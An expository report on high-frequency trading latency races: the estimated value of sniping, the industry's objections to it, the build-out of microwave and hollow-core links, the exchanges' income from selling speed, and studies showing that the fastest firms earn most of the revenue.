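The worldwide estimate applies the rate of 0.42 basis points to the value of all share trading on the world's main exchanges. For 2018, this gives $4.8 billion, which implies about $114 trillion of trading. Adjusting for that year's calmer markets lowers the estimate to $4.7 billion. American exchanges account for nearly 60% of the total, although the study includes no messages from them.

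### The ceiling on the prize

A single firm that won every FTSE 100 race on the London exchange would have taken in about £27 million a year. The most successful firm won 21% of the races. If those races were worth the average amount, it made about £5.6 million a year before paying for its equipment. Winning every race would have multiplied that by less than five, and once the firm was reliably first, even faster machines would have earned it nothing more.

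Other people's behaviour limits what snipers can earn. A sniper has to wait for a price to jump, and can then trade only as many shares as others are still offering to buy or sell at the old price. A faster computer increases neither the number of jumps nor the number of shares on offer. If snipers became so effective that slower traders offered fewer shares, snipers would have less to earn.

The daily figures support this. Race profits ranged from about £82,000 on the quietest day to £272,000 on the busiest, and differences in trading volume account for 81% of the variation. Profits stayed roughly flat as a proportion of trading. Firms are unlikely to have changed their speed much in nine weeks, so the London data cannot show directly what happens when everyone gets faster. The earlier study of Chicago and New York, where opportunities became much shorter but no more valuable, is better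 evidence on that.

The races are worth more in turbulent markets. The worldwide estimate for 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, is about $7 billion. It is not a new measurement, because it applies the relationships found in 2015 to the volume and volatility of 2020. All these totals cover only shares and leave out futures, government bonds, currencies and options. The prize across every market that uses a limit order book must therefore be larger, but nobody has measured it in the same way.

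### How much depends on the definition

The length of the window has a large effect on the results.

| Window | Races per FTSE 100 share per day | Share of volume, FTSE 350 | Profits as a share of all trading (basis points) | Fall in the cost of liquidity if races ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| 100 microseconds | 389 | 13% | 0.26 | 9% |
| Main estimate (about 200 on average) | 537 | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
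| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 1 millisecond | 768 | 40% | 0.68 | 35% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

The profit per race hardly changes with the length of the window, so the choice of window mainly determines how much trading counts as racing. There is a case for a long window, because firms with slightly older equipment may lose by a millisecond or more and still be racing. But a trader who acts 3 milliseconds after another has had time to see the first trade, or a new price on another exchange, and may be responding to that. The main estimate has the clearest justification because it rules out reactions to the first message. Across the full range of windows, estimates of the worldwide prize in 2018 run from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

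Even the longest window misses some races. If one firm is far enough ahead, its rivals can see that the quote has gone and don't send a message, so the exchange has no failed order to record.

### The industry's objections

The FIA European Principal Traders Association (FIA EPTA), which represents 28 trading firms, responded to the working paper in *FCA Occasional Paper "Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" – Comments from FIA EPTA* (2020). Its members include firms of the kind that win these races, but several of its points deserve an answer.

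The association's first objection is that in most of the races nobody tried to cancel the quote, so its owner may have been content to trade. Counting only races with a cancellation attempt would remove about 70% of them. The association made this change and also deducted closing auctions, where nobody can snipe, which cut the UK total from £60 million to £13.5 million. Applying a window of 50 microseconds as well reduced it to £3.1 million.

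These totals look too low. When snipers took a trader's offer in a race, the trader lost an average of 1.8 basis points within ten seconds, so these traders were probably not content with the trades. Many did try to cancel, but too late for the main window. When Aquilina and colleagues required a cancellation attempt but allowed 3 milliseconds for the race, they found about 85% as many races as in their main estimate, although a longer window also lets in more races of every kind. The deduction for auctions seems to subtract them twice, since the UK estimate by Aquilina and colleagues already uses only regular-hours trading. Their own estimate with a 50-microsecond window and no cancellation rule is about £30 million.

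The objection has more force for institutional investors, who, FIA EPTA points out, often use programs that post offers and wait. The study does not separate them from market makers. An investor who had already decided to sell may not much mind selling to a sniper, because selling at once would have meant paying the spread. The money still went to the sniper, but the harm to that investor was smaller than the figures imply.

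The association also complains that nobody can trade at the midpoint, the price used to calculate profit. A firm that had to pay half the spread to close its position would give up about 3 basis points, more than the average race earned. But racing firms buy about as often as they sell, and many also post quotes, so they can often close positions without paying the spread. The exchange's fee for large traders was only 0.15 basis points.

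When the 2015 data were recorded, the parties to a trade on the London exchange heard about it before the public feed reported it, by about 12 microseconds according to Aquilina and colleagues. The exchange has since removed this head start, so the data must include some races that would no longer happen. Most of the races probably did not depend on it. In about 86% of them, the best price on the relevant side of the book had not moved in the previous 100 microseconds, which suggests that the news came from somewhere other than a trade on that book.

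The weakest step is extrapolating from London to the world. By FIA EPTA's count, the exchange handles about 2.6% of global electronic share trading. Market structure also differs between countries. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) notes that the London races took place at one venue, in a market without the official best price that the United States compiles from all its exchanges. In 2015 and 2016, American traders who relied on that combined feed saw new quotes about 1,128 microseconds after they appeared, while traders with direct feeds saw them within tens of microseconds. Such delays may create more sniping per dollar traded than in London. Other countries may have less, so the worldwide estimate could be too low or too high. Aquilina and colleagues offer it only as a guide to the order of magnitude, and it supports little more precision than "a few billion dollars a year in shares".

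### What newer data add

Newer studies cover markets faster than London was in 2015, but most use public feeds, which again leave out the losers. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) examined four US shares from December 2023 to December 2025. The most common gap between consecutive events in the order book was about 29 microseconds. They take this to be the time the exchange's systems need to announce an event and receive a reply.

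About 25% of events came too soon after the previous one to be reactions to it. Some of these were coincidences, and others were probably several firms responding to the same signal. The pattern resembles London's, but the 25% can't be compared with London's 22% of volume, because it is a share of events, and only about 2% of events are trades. Noble and colleagues say that working out who wins such races, and how often, would require private data from the exchange.

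Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, used more than a year of data on Nasdaq-100 futures from CME, the Chicago futures exchange. The exchange's matching computer often handled consecutive transactions less than a microsecond apart, but a second computer, which reported them to the market, could send only one packet about every 7.5 microseconds. A burst of activity therefore reached traders as evenly spaced packets, and a firm that could process each packet in less than 7.5 microseconds never fell behind.

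The activity on either side of these tiny gaps was mostly ordinary quote changes, with signs of racing after trades. Maciejewski leaves open why the orders arrived so close together. Racing is an obvious possible explanation, but the feed doesn't include the failed orders that could confirm it. The gaps also don't show how much money was at stake, since a £2 prize is worth the same whether the winner is ahead by ten microseconds or half a microsecond.

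Races can also be studied in cryptocurrency markets. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) points out that anyone can see failed attempts to trade on blockchains, the shared public ledgers that record cryptocurrency transactions. Failed attempts there also cost money, while a losing message on an ordinary exchange is usually free or nearly so.

Some of these markets use a pool that quotes a price by formula and cannot change it until the next batch of transactions. Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, studied four such pools between June and August 2026. They calculate that updating the price every second instead of every twelve would cut the expected price move between updates by 84.5%. The amount a sniper can take from one stale price in these pools depends heavily on how often the pool can update, which the sniper does not control.

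*A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) examines arbitrage on two cryptocurrency exchanges and finds that the time between the two halves of a trade became shorter while the profit on each trade fell. The paper tentatively attributes this to increased competition. Unlike the Chicago and New York data, this result suggests that in some markets races can become less profitable as they get faster.

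## What firms paid to become faster, and who was paid

A trading firm that wants to win these races has to shorten every step between a price change and the arrival of its order. On the route from Chicago to New York, the signal starts when the price of a future moves at CME's data centre in Aurora, outside Chicago. It travels about 1,180 km to one of the data centres in northern New Jersey where US shares trade, and a last stretch of cable takes it to the firm's computer. It enters through the network card and reaches the program that decides whether to trade. The order then goes to the exchange's matching engine, the computer that keeps the order book.

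Around 2010 the trip between the cities took more than 7 milliseconds, while a fast firm's own equipment took about 5 microseconds to respond. Firms could therefore save by far the most time by shortening the trip.

### A cable and its successors

The fibre-optic cable that linked the two cities from the mid-1980s ran beside railway lines and dipped south to Pittsburgh. Shkilko and Sokolov (2016), in *Every cloud has a silver lining*, put the detour at about 300 miles. In August 2010 a company called Spread Networks opened a much straighter cable through the Appalachian Mountains, built for an estimated $300 million.

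Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, measured how quickly news travelled over the cable and its successors. For every millisecond in which the S&P 500 future changed price in Aurora, on 558 trading days between April 2010 and August 2012, they tracked offers for the SPY fund in New Jersey over the next 30 milliseconds. The delay before those offers changed shows how long the news took to arrive. They also reconstructed 15 microwave networks from the public licence records of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator.

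| Link | One way (milliseconds) | Round trip (milliseconds) | Estimated cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older cables, early 2010 | 7.25 to 7.95 | 14.5 to 15.9 | not known |
| Spread Networks cable, August 2010 | 6.65 | 13.3 | $300 million |
| Microwave networks, 2011 to 2012 | 4.2 to 5.2 | 8.4 to 10.4 | $4.5 to $20 million each |
| Fastest microwave link, 2016 | 3.98 | 7.96 | not known |
| Light in a straight line | 3.93 | 7.86 | |

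The 2016 time comes from *Trading at the Speed of Light*, a history by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie based on 337 interviews, and is cited here from a Cato Institute review of the book. Spread improved its equipment and by October 2012 had cut the round trip to 12.98 milliseconds, according to Converge Digest. It could not cut the time much more, because light travels through glass at about two-thirds of its speed in air. Even a perfectly straight glass cable would need nearly 6 milliseconds each way.

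AT&T opened a chain of 34 microwave hops between New York and Chicago in 1949 to carry telephone calls and television. The revival of microwave radio for trading was largely secret. Most of the licences belonged to companies such as Thought Transmissions and High Voltage Communications, which kept the users' identities out of the records. The first trading network had all its licences by the autumn of 2010, a few months after Spread's cable opened.

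In late 2017 the telecommunications company Zayo agreed to buy Spread Networks for $127 million, about 42% of what the cable had reportedly cost. By then Spread had more than 60 customers but used less than a quarter of the cable's 432 fibres, and its revenue was running at $22.8 million a year. The price does not measure the owners' total loss, because they had collected fees for seven years. Zayo was now paying for a busy telecommunications route with plenty of spare capacity. Fibre no longer delivered the news first, but it still carried far more data than radio and kept working in bad weather.

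### Why the fastest networks were the cheapest

Microwaves travel in straight lines, and the curve of the Earth limits each hop between towers to about 70 km. A network from Chicago to New Jersey therefore needs about 20 hops or more. Its delay beyond the theoretical minimum has two parts, which Laughlin and colleagues write in effect as

*N*·*r* + *d*/*c*,

where *N* is the number of hops, *r* is the delay in each hop's radio equipment, *d* is the extra distance caused by zigzags, and *c* is the speed of light. With *r* at 10 microseconds, two of the networks compare as follows.

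| Network | Hops | Extra distance | Delay from radios | Delay from distance | Total extra delay | Cost at $250,000 a hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson Microwave | 20 | 9 km | 200 µs | 30 µs | 230 µs | $5 million |
| SW Networks | 77 | 150 km | 770 µs | 500 µs | 1,270 µs | $19 million |

The slower network would have cost nearly four times as much to build, and its signals would have arrived a millisecond later. Every extra tower added delay and expense, so planning the route well mattered more than having a large budget. Laughlin and colleagues estimated that a newcomer could match or beat the best existing networks for $5 million to $8 million.

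That opening did not last. By 2014, MacKenzie was told that firms could hardly place another dish on the towers nearest the straight line, because others had already rented the space and new dishes might interfere with theirs (*Be grateful for drizzle*, 2014). This protected McKay Brothers, which owned the fastest link. The early leaders in speed now also led in tower space, which is harder to copy. *Just how fast?* (MacKenzie 2019) counts 17 links built since 2010, but only three firms still in the race.

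Laughlin and colleagues estimate the total cost at more than $500 million, including the cable and about $250 million to build the microwave networks and run them for five years. Part of that money went to landlords. At a typical rate of $100 a month for each foot of tower that an antenna occupied, rent for the networks came to about $10 million a year.

They also estimated the prize for speed at $500 million over 28 months. About 15% of all SPY trading in their sample, or 20 billion shares, was a direct response to moves in the futures price, and a typical move was worth 2.5 cents a share. The estimate assumes that every one of those shares earned the full 2.5 cents, so its match with the cost is weak support for the sniping model, in which spending on speed rises until it equals the prize. Budish and colleagues found $75 million a year for the same pair of securities, or about $175 million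 over 28 months. Neither figure gives the return on the investment, because the networks also carried signals for many other trades.

Once signals travelled at nearly the speed of light, a faster link could gain very little. Yet from early 2012, some of the response in New Jersey to a price change in Aurora began in less than 3.93 milliseconds, before any signal could have arrived. Laughlin and colleagues suggest that programs had begun to predict the change, for example from the balance of offers to buy and sell the futures contract, or that firms were sending orders to both places at prearranged times.

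### The last few hundred metres

Because the long leg could hardly be made any faster, rival networks competed over the short distances at each end. CME did not let them put dishes on the roof of its data centre, so they used towers several hundred metres away and ran cable from there. Bloomberg revealed in 2017 that a company affiliated with Jump Trading, a large high-frequency firm, had paid $14 million for a field across the road from the data centre. An antenna there saved perhaps a microsecond. MacKenzie reports that the two remaining competitors had to build antennas nearby too.

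The data centre's owner then built a tower more than 100 metres high inside the grounds, at least 30 metres closer than any of those antennas. All the competitors would have to rent space on it from the owner, and the $14 million position lost much of its value within about two years. MacKenzie's sources told him that every dish on the tower would have the same length of cable to the data centre, so the tower ended that contest.

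Exchanges and data-centre owners also control distances inside the building. A rack for 30 to 40 computers cost about $1,500 to $15,000 a month in 2014, and a locked cage for a large firm could easily cost more than $1 million a year. In Aurora, firms nearer the exchange's computers got coiled cables so that every firm's cable was the same length. Some other data centres charged more for a closer position.

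Faster connections to the exchange cost more too. A 100-byte message takes 80 nanoseconds to pass through a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, and 800 nanoseconds through one that carries one gigabit a second. That difference would decide most races between otherwise equal firms.

A firm trading shares also needed prices from the other exchanges in New Jersey. According to MacKenzie, Nasdaq sold a link from a rival exchange's data centre 105 microseconds away for $7,500 a month. It planned to charge $10,000 for one from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE).

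### From software to circuits

In ordinary software, the network card copies an incoming message into the computer's memory. The processor reads it, updates the program's own copy of the order book, applies the trading rule and hands any order back to the card. Every handover takes time. When Maciejewski timed a working system in 2026, reading a message and updating the book took about 7 microseconds if one part of the program passed the message to another, and about 1 microsecond if a single part did both. Neither figure includes the time needed to decide on a trade or send an order.

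The fastest firms were already faster than this years earlier. In 2011, people in the industry told MacKenzie that a system could respond to a signal in 5 microseconds. By September 2018, according to data from Eurex, a large European futures exchange, the response time had fallen to 84 nanoseconds, in which light travels about 25 metres.

Software on a general-purpose processor is too slow for this, so firms put the network connection and the trading rule together on a programmable chip called a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). Engineers arrange its circuits for one narrow job, such as sending a prepared order when a particular price rises by a set amount. Messages from the exchange go straight from the cable through those circuits, while the main processor works out new rules in the background. A custom chip, with circuits fixed at the factory, can be faster still, but it costs much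 more to design, and engineers can't rearrange it when an exchange changes its message format.

The added speed reduced flexibility. A chip can do only a little work in 84 nanoseconds, so the decision has to be simple and prepared in advance. This speed is most useful for trades that a firm already knows it wants to make.

### The race by 2026

The newest cables guide light through a hollow, gas-filled core instead of solid glass, so it travels at almost its speed in a vacuum. A *Wall Street Journal* report from December 2020, reposted as *Hollow-Core Fibre*, named Jump and DRW, another Chicago firm, among the users. Traders then used hollow-core cable for several hundred yards at most, often between a data centre and a nearby tower. Converge Digest (2023) reported that by January 2023 the network company euNetworks had a 40 km hollow-core route from Basildon, in Essex, to the London Stock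 Exchange.

In November 2026, Cui Shuang reported in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that researchers had sent data both ways through 1,007 km of hollow-core fibre at 3.43 milliseconds per 1,000 km, which is within 3% of the speed of light in a vacuum. At that speed, a signal would cross Spread's 825-mile route in about 4.6 milliseconds, about 2 milliseconds faster than through the original cable. The best microwave link would still be faster because its path is straighter, but hollow-core fibre would carry far more data and would not fail in the rain.

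Cost is the main obstacle to wider use of hollow-core fibre. An expert at China Telecom told Cui that it costs hundreds of times as much as ordinary fibre, and that trading lines are therefore its natural first market. One securities line between Guangdong and Hong Kong already uses it. Analysts quoted in *Ten years to scale hollow-core fiber* (Kendall, 2026) expect large-scale use to take years.

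Microwaves cannot cross an ocean, because the towers need a line of sight to each other. Two companies applied to build 300-metre masts on the Kent coast to cut about ten microseconds from the route between London and Frankfurt, but the local council refused in 2017. Shortwave radio can reach over the horizon by bouncing off the upper atmosphere, and MacKenzie describes antennas near Chicago that firms were almost certainly using to test it. Shortwave carries little data and depends on the time of day and the state of the Sun, but a message that a price has gone up or down needs very few bits. Two experienced network builders told MacKenzie they thought that a hundred or more low-orbit satellites could carry trading signals around the world at a cost the industry might afford. Both ideas were still prospects in 2019.

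Meanwhile, some firms had begun to share routes instead of building rival ones. *How high-frequency trading hit a speed bump* (Meyer, Bullock and Rennison, 2018) describes Go West, a route between Chicago and Tokyo that DRW, Jump and others built together. The head of another trading firm recalled his reply to an earlier proposal for such a route: "our first choice is nobody builds it". He explained that everyone would have had to pay for it, and that his firm cared more about relative speed than absolute speed. His firm faced the prisoner's dilemma of the sniping model.

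### What happened when it rained

Heavy rain and snow interrupt microwave signals, so in bad weather firms with microwave links on the Chicago route had to switch to cable or stop trading. Shkilko and Sokolov realised that these interruptions were a natural experiment, because they removed the fastest firms' lead for an hour or so at a time for reasons unrelated to the market.

They collected readings every 15 minutes from 83 weather stations between Chicago and New York in 2011 and 2012, when only a small group of firms had access to microwave links. They then compared trading in 100 exchange-traded funds, such as SPY, during wet and dry periods, adjusting for market volatility. About a tenth of the periods counted as very wet, and these spells lasted 49 minutes on average.

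Trading became cheaper when it rained. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in the *Journal of Finance*, found that prices moved against market makers after a trade by up to 6.7% less, a measure of their losses to better-timed traders. The effective spread narrowed by up to 5.2%. They also confirmed that markets in New Jersey responded to those in Chicago 2 milliseconds later in bad weather, which is exactly the difference in transmission time between microwave and cable.

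Rain's effect on traders' moods is unlikely to explain the result, because it held when Shkilko and Sokolov used only the weather in Ohio, which every network crossed but where few financial firms are based. Rain also didn't change trading costs for the futures in Chicago. This fits the explanation that rain disrupted the networks, because nearly all the news travelled from Chicago to New Jersey.

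Around the start of 2013, one network owner stopped reserving its link for a few firms and began selling the prices it carried to anyone who paid a modest subscription. (The description fits McKay Brothers and its sister company Quincy Data, though neither is named in the study.) Other providers followed, and rain no longer affected trading costs. Shkilko and Sokolov found lower spreads, lower volatility and more trading in the three months after the change than in the three months before it. This comparison is weaker than the one based on rain, since other things may have changed that winter, but the two results agree.

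Bill Harts, writing for the Modern Markets Initiative, an industry group, took the study as support for high-frequency trading because costs rose while few firms had microwave links and fell once everyone could use them. The study supports him on that point, but it doesn't justify the race for speed. Costs were also lower when rain made everyone slower, so it was the gap between fast and slow traders that raised costs.

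This result fits better with models in which fast snipers pick off slower market makers than with the simplest sniping model, which has a constant spread and does not predict it. The contrast with Stockholm, where market makers bought most of the extra speed, also makes sense, because the firms with the fastest links between Chicago and New Jersey mostly used them to take other people's quotes.

### What the exchanges earned

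Network owners competed with one another, and Spread lost its lead to radio within about a year. An exchange is safer from such competition. A firm can trade fastest on Nasdaq only from Nasdaq's data centre, and a connection there gives no advantage in a race at the NYSE.

*A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) used company filings to estimate what the three main US exchange groups earned from speed in 2015.

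| $ million, 2015 | BATS | Nasdaq | NYSE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market data | 114 | 222 to 267 | 219 to 242 | 555 to 623 |
| Colocation and connections | 64 | 121 to 139 | 252 to 282 | 437 to 485 |
| Less income from the slower official feed | | | | 317 |
| Income from speed | | | | 675 to 790 |

Nasdaq's income from colocation and connections grew by 16% a year between 2006 and 2017, and its income from its own data feeds grew by 11% a year. Extrapolating the total from 2015 at an assumed 10% a year gives $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2022.

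Ordinary trading fees brought in far less. After rebates, the buyer and the seller each paid an average of about a hundredth of a cent per share, or about a dollar on 10,000 shares.

The same growth rate implies that exchanges earned about $1 billion from speed in 2018. That is about a third of the American race prize that year, which the worldwide estimate by Aquilina and colleagues put at nearly $3 billion. Both figures are rough, and banks and brokers also buy fast data for reasons other than racing. Still, snipers probably passed a substantial part of what they took from investors on to the exchanges.

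Meyer and colleagues report that Wolverine Trading, a Chicago firm, complained to regulators that its NYSE data fees had risen by more than 700% in eight years. Each connection to an exchange such as the NYSE or Nasdaq cost $10,000 to $22,000 a month. Nasdaq at one time offered four levels of colocation. The top level was about two microseconds faster than the cheapest and cost roughly ten times as much.

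### Why an exchange might prefer the race

Budish and colleagues ask whether an exchange would choose to end sniping by switching to frequent auctions. In their model, exchanges first choose a market design and set their prices. Trading firms then decide which exchanges to buy speed from, and then trading begins.

US rules let any exchange trade any listed share and bar exchanges from filling orders at a worse price than another exchange is offering. Investors can therefore switch between exchanges at almost no cost, and competition pushes trading fees towards zero. Competition does not push down the price of speed in the same way, because each exchange is the only seller of fast access to its own market.

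Suppose two exchanges each earn $10 million a year from selling speed. One switches to auctions. Investors move to it because sniping no longer widens the spread, and it can charge them part of what they save, with fees of, say, $15 million a year. Then the other exchange copies it. Investors can now choose between two equally good markets, so trading fees fall back towards zero. Neither exchange can sell speed any more, so each has lost the $10 million a year it began with.

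An exchange has little reason to introduce a new design first if it expects its rival to copy the design within months. The rival would copy it because it would attract business. Budish and colleagues show that exchanges can therefore keep the existing design indefinitely without an explicit agreement.

The theory fits the large US stock exchanges, which have kept continuous trading. It applies less well to CME, whose main futures have no close rival elsewhere, so competition does not hold down its trading fees in the same way. CME might be able to recover lost speed income by raising those fees.

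The exchanges have argued in SEC filings that trading and data are joint products of one business, so regulators should judge the combined price. On this view, customers get low trading fees in return for expensive data. Budish and colleagues' own figures support part of this, since most exchanges pay their largest customers slightly more in rebates than they charge them to trade. But the bargain suits some customers better than others. Firms that need the fastest access pay fees for it, and investors pay again through wider spreads when those firms snipe.

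Exchange companies have also played down the value of speed. Lynn Martin ran the data business of the NYSE's parent company, and that business was selling capacity on the Go West route when she spoke to Meyer and colleagues. She told them that speed had set firms apart when trading moved from floors to screens, but that access to increasingly complex information now mattered more.

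## Why the fastest few firms earned most of the revenue

Exchanges and network owners took part of what fast firms earned, and the firms divided the rest very unevenly. Three firms won more than half of the London races in the largest shares. But races are only part of a trading firm's business, so judging what speed was worth to each firm requires its total trading revenue and a measure of how quickly it reacts.

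*Risk and return in high-frequency trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2019) used records from Sweden's financial regulator that identified the buyer and seller in every trade in 25 large companies' shares, on all venues, from 2010 to 2014. Sixteen high-frequency firms traded enough to include, and all of them also operated in other countries. The Swedish figures below come from the 2017 working paper of the same title. The published version reaches the same main conclusion, that differences in relative latency account for large differences in performance.

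### Timing the firms

Trading records do not show when a firm received a piece of news. Baron and colleagues therefore measured reactions from the moment someone accepted one of the firm's standing offers, an event the firm would notice but could not schedule. If the firm then accepted someone else's offer for the same share on the same exchange within a second, they counted the time between the two trades as a reaction time. They measured each firm's speed each month by a reaction time so short that only one in a thousand of its reactions was faster.

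The measure may understate the speed of firms that respond mainly to other signals, such as prices in another market. Coincidence is a smaller problem, because the researchers calculated that two unrelated trades would almost never fall within 50 microseconds of each other.

The firms differed enormously in speed. The fastest tenth reacted in about 42 microseconds or less, the median firm in 22 milliseconds, and the slowest tenth in half a second or more. Half a second is still quick for a person, but it is about 12,000 times as long as 42 microseconds. Revenue also varied widely, with the median firm taking in about 7,000 kronor a day and the top tenth more than 61,000. About a quarter of the firms lost money even before costs.

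### First place and the top five

Baron and colleagues then estimated how revenue depended on a firm's speed rank, adjusting for trading style, such as how long firms held shares and how large their positions became.

| Speed rank that month | Added revenue (kronor a day) | Estimated revenue (kronor a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the top five | | 10,894 |
| Second to fifth | 15,451 | 26,345 |
| First | a further 24,639 | 50,984 |

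After adjustments for trading style, the fastest firm earned nearly five times as much as a slow one. Without them, it earned about seven times as much. These are large gaps between competitors, though far smaller than the 12,000-fold range of reaction times. Both ratios are imprecise because the standard error of each premium in the table is about half the premium.

The fastest firm's estimated revenue was about $6,500 a day, or $1.6 million a year, at the exchange rate of late 2014. All the high-frequency firms together earned roughly $8 million a year from these 25 shares.

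To separate rank from absolute speed, the researchers first compared revenue with reaction time alone. Firms earned about 14,000 kronor less a day for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of their reaction time. When the researchers also accounted for whether a firm ranked first or in the top five, the difference fell to about 1,000 kronor, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Once a firm's rank was known, its reaction time therefore added little to a prediction of its revenue.

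*The Importance of Low Latency to Order Book Imbalance Trading Strategies* (2020) shows the same effect in a simulated market where trading programs used the same strategy and differed only in their distance from the exchange, which was set at random each day. The nearest program did well even when it was very far away, and the second and third nearest did poorly even when they were close.

The Swedish result also holds for a measure of speed based on order rather than elapsed time. When a trade used up every offer at one price, Baron and colleagues recorded which firm was first to post a new one there. The firm that most often came first earned about 52,000 kronor a day more than others in the top five. The result was less clear for a third measure, the average of a firm's reaction times under a millisecond, which showed no reliable premium for first place.

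### More trades, or better ones?

The faster firms earned more mainly because they traded more. A firm outside the top five traded about 200 million kronor of shares a day, one in the top five about 400 million, and the fastest about 680 million. Revenue per krona traded had no stable relationship with speed. Baron and colleagues conclude that the fastest firms reached more of the opportunities before they disappeared, but were no better than others at interpreting information.

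Speed probably did improve individual trades a little, judging by the same study's results. When a top-five firm accepted somebody's offer, the price moved about 4.6 basis points in the firm's favour over the next ten seconds, against 4.0 for slower firms. When others accepted a top-five firm's quotes, it did about half a basis point better than slower firms, which roughly broke even. Daily revenue per krona is noisy enough to hide an effect of that size.

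### Seven firms that changed places

Fast firms may also have better engineers or better forecasts, which could explain their revenue instead of speed. A cleaner test is to track a firm's revenue when its speed rank changes. The Stockholm exchange offered faster colocation in March 2011 and again in September 2012, and not every firm bought it at once.

Across the two upgrades, three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down. Baron and colleagues left out firms whose rank stayed the same, including some that had become faster. Average daily revenue rose from 9,537 to 52,770 kronor for the firms that moved up, and from 31,557 to 32,811 kronor for those that moved down. Daily trading volume rose by about 120 million kronor in the first group and fell by about 50 million in the second.

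Baron and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only suggestive, because there are just seven firms. The firms that moved up had been earning less than a third as much as the others, so some of their gain may have been a recovery from a poor month. They may also have improved their software when they bought the faster connection.

An early draft of the Stockholm study by Brogaard and colleagues found that firms that bought the 2012 upgrade lost less to better-informed traders and took a larger share of market making. This is some further evidence that faster firms win more business.

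### Five years without catching up

The same firms kept winning month after month, which suggests they weren't just lucky. A Swedish firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month was, on average, 0.63 standard deviations above it in the next. For most mutual funds, by contrast, past performance is a weak predictor of future performance.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. Four equal firms give an index of 0.25, and three give 0.33. For high-frequency trading revenue in Sweden, half-year averages of the index stayed between 0.28 and 0.35, with no trend over the five years. The researchers calculated the index day by day and counted only firms that made money, so a firm's lucky day looks like market power. This somewhat inflates the level of the index but matters less for the trend.

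Meanwhile, the leading firms were all getting faster. The leader's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to 10 in 2014, and the rest of the top five, which had been far behind, nearly caught up. The firms' combined trading tripled, from 1.6 billion kronor a day in early 2010 to 4.9 billion in late 2014, while their combined revenue rose only from about 166,000 to 193,000 kronor a day. Revenue was higher in between, so the two endpoints understate the trend, but the firms still earned less than half as much per krona traded in late 2014 as in early 2010.

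This resembles the constant prize that Budish and colleagues found between Chicago and New York. But Hollifield, Sandås and Todd (2017), in *Latency Arbitrage When Markets Become Faster*, found that 77% of the cross-market arbitrage opportunities in their 2009 to 2013 sample occurred in 2009, and only 10% in the last three years. They attribute the decline to a faster trading system. Fewer opportunities don't necessarily mean less revenue, and 2009 was a turbulent year, but the result suggests that the prize may not be fixed in every market.

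In the Swedish study, firms already trading a share earned an average of 1,430 kronor a day from it. Firms that had just begun trading it lost about 470 kronor a day in the first month and 1,620 in the second. These entrants may have been established firms expanding into another share. They were also slower. Firms already trading the share averaged 15 milliseconds, and entrants were 44 milliseconds slower than that in the first month and 135 milliseconds slower in the second.

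Entrants were nearly four times as likely to stop trading the share on any given day, with a risk of about 0.2% instead of 0.05%. (The paper's text puts the extra risk at 1.4% a day. Its table implies about 0.15%, which is easier to square with a sample of 16 firms and 25 shares.)

### The S&P 500 future

An earlier study, *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014), covered a much larger market, the S&P 500 future. It used records from the US futures regulator to follow 85 high-frequency trading accounts between August 2010 and August 2012. These accounts made up about 54% of trading in the first month. Some firms had several accounts, so there were probably fewer than 85 firms.

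The researchers divided the accounts by how often they accepted other traders' offers instead of posting their own.

| Type of account | Share of its trading that accepts others' offers | Average revenue per day |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | more than 60% | $74,000 |
| Mixed | 20% to 60% | $27,910 |
| Passive | less than 20% | $12,600 |

In August 2010, aggressive high-frequency accounts earned about 44% of their money from other high-frequency accounts, measured one minute after each trade. The cost to everyone else was about 0.22 basis points of the value traded, or $1.10 on a contract worth about $50,000. In Sweden, the cost ranged from 0.11 to 0.43 basis points.

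Accounts that ranked higher on speed earned more revenue in all three types, and the link was strongest for aggressive accounts. Absolute speed may also have mattered. An earlier draft of the futures study, *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012), found that relative speed mattered for aggressive accounts and absolute speed for mixed ones. The case that rank matters is strongest where firms compete to take the same offers.

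Speed alone may not explain all of this revenue. Baron and colleagues split each account's profit by how long the price moves behind it lasted. Aggressive accounts lost money on the shortest moves, probably because they paid the spread, and made it back on moves lasting between 1,000 and 100,000 transactions. At about ten transactions a second, that is between a minute and a half and nearly three hours. Passive accounts earned the spread quickly and lost some of it later. The calculation covers only one month, but it suggests that many of the highest-earning firms needed good forecasts as well as fast machines.

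As in Sweden, concentration did not fall. The Herfindahl index of profits started at 0.36 in 2010 among aggressive accounts and showed no trend, while among passive accounts it rose from 0.29 to 0.55. New aggressive accounts lost money on average in their first month, and they were 1.9 percentage points more likely than established ones to leave on any given day. New passive accounts had no clear disadvantage, which suggests that entry was hardest where a firm had to beat others to an offer.

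Part of the gap between the averages for newcomers and established firms would exist even if no firm improved with experience, because firms that lose money tend to leave the market. Baron and colleagues raise this possibility in the 2012 draft. These exits don't explain why the firms at the top stayed there.

### What the accounts show

In the simplest sniping model, firms spend all their earnings from races on getting faster. Company filings from the period show a very different pattern. Baron and colleagues collected figures for five firms: Virtu, GETCO, Flow Traders, Jump and KCG, which GETCO formed by merging with Knight Capital in 2013.

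| Firm and years | Trading revenue (millions a year) | Communications and data, share of revenue | Margin after listed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtu, 2011 to 2015 | $449 to $758 | 9% to 10% | 27% to 45% |
| GETCO, 2009 to 2012 | $527 to $955 | 5% to 17% | 38% to 60% |
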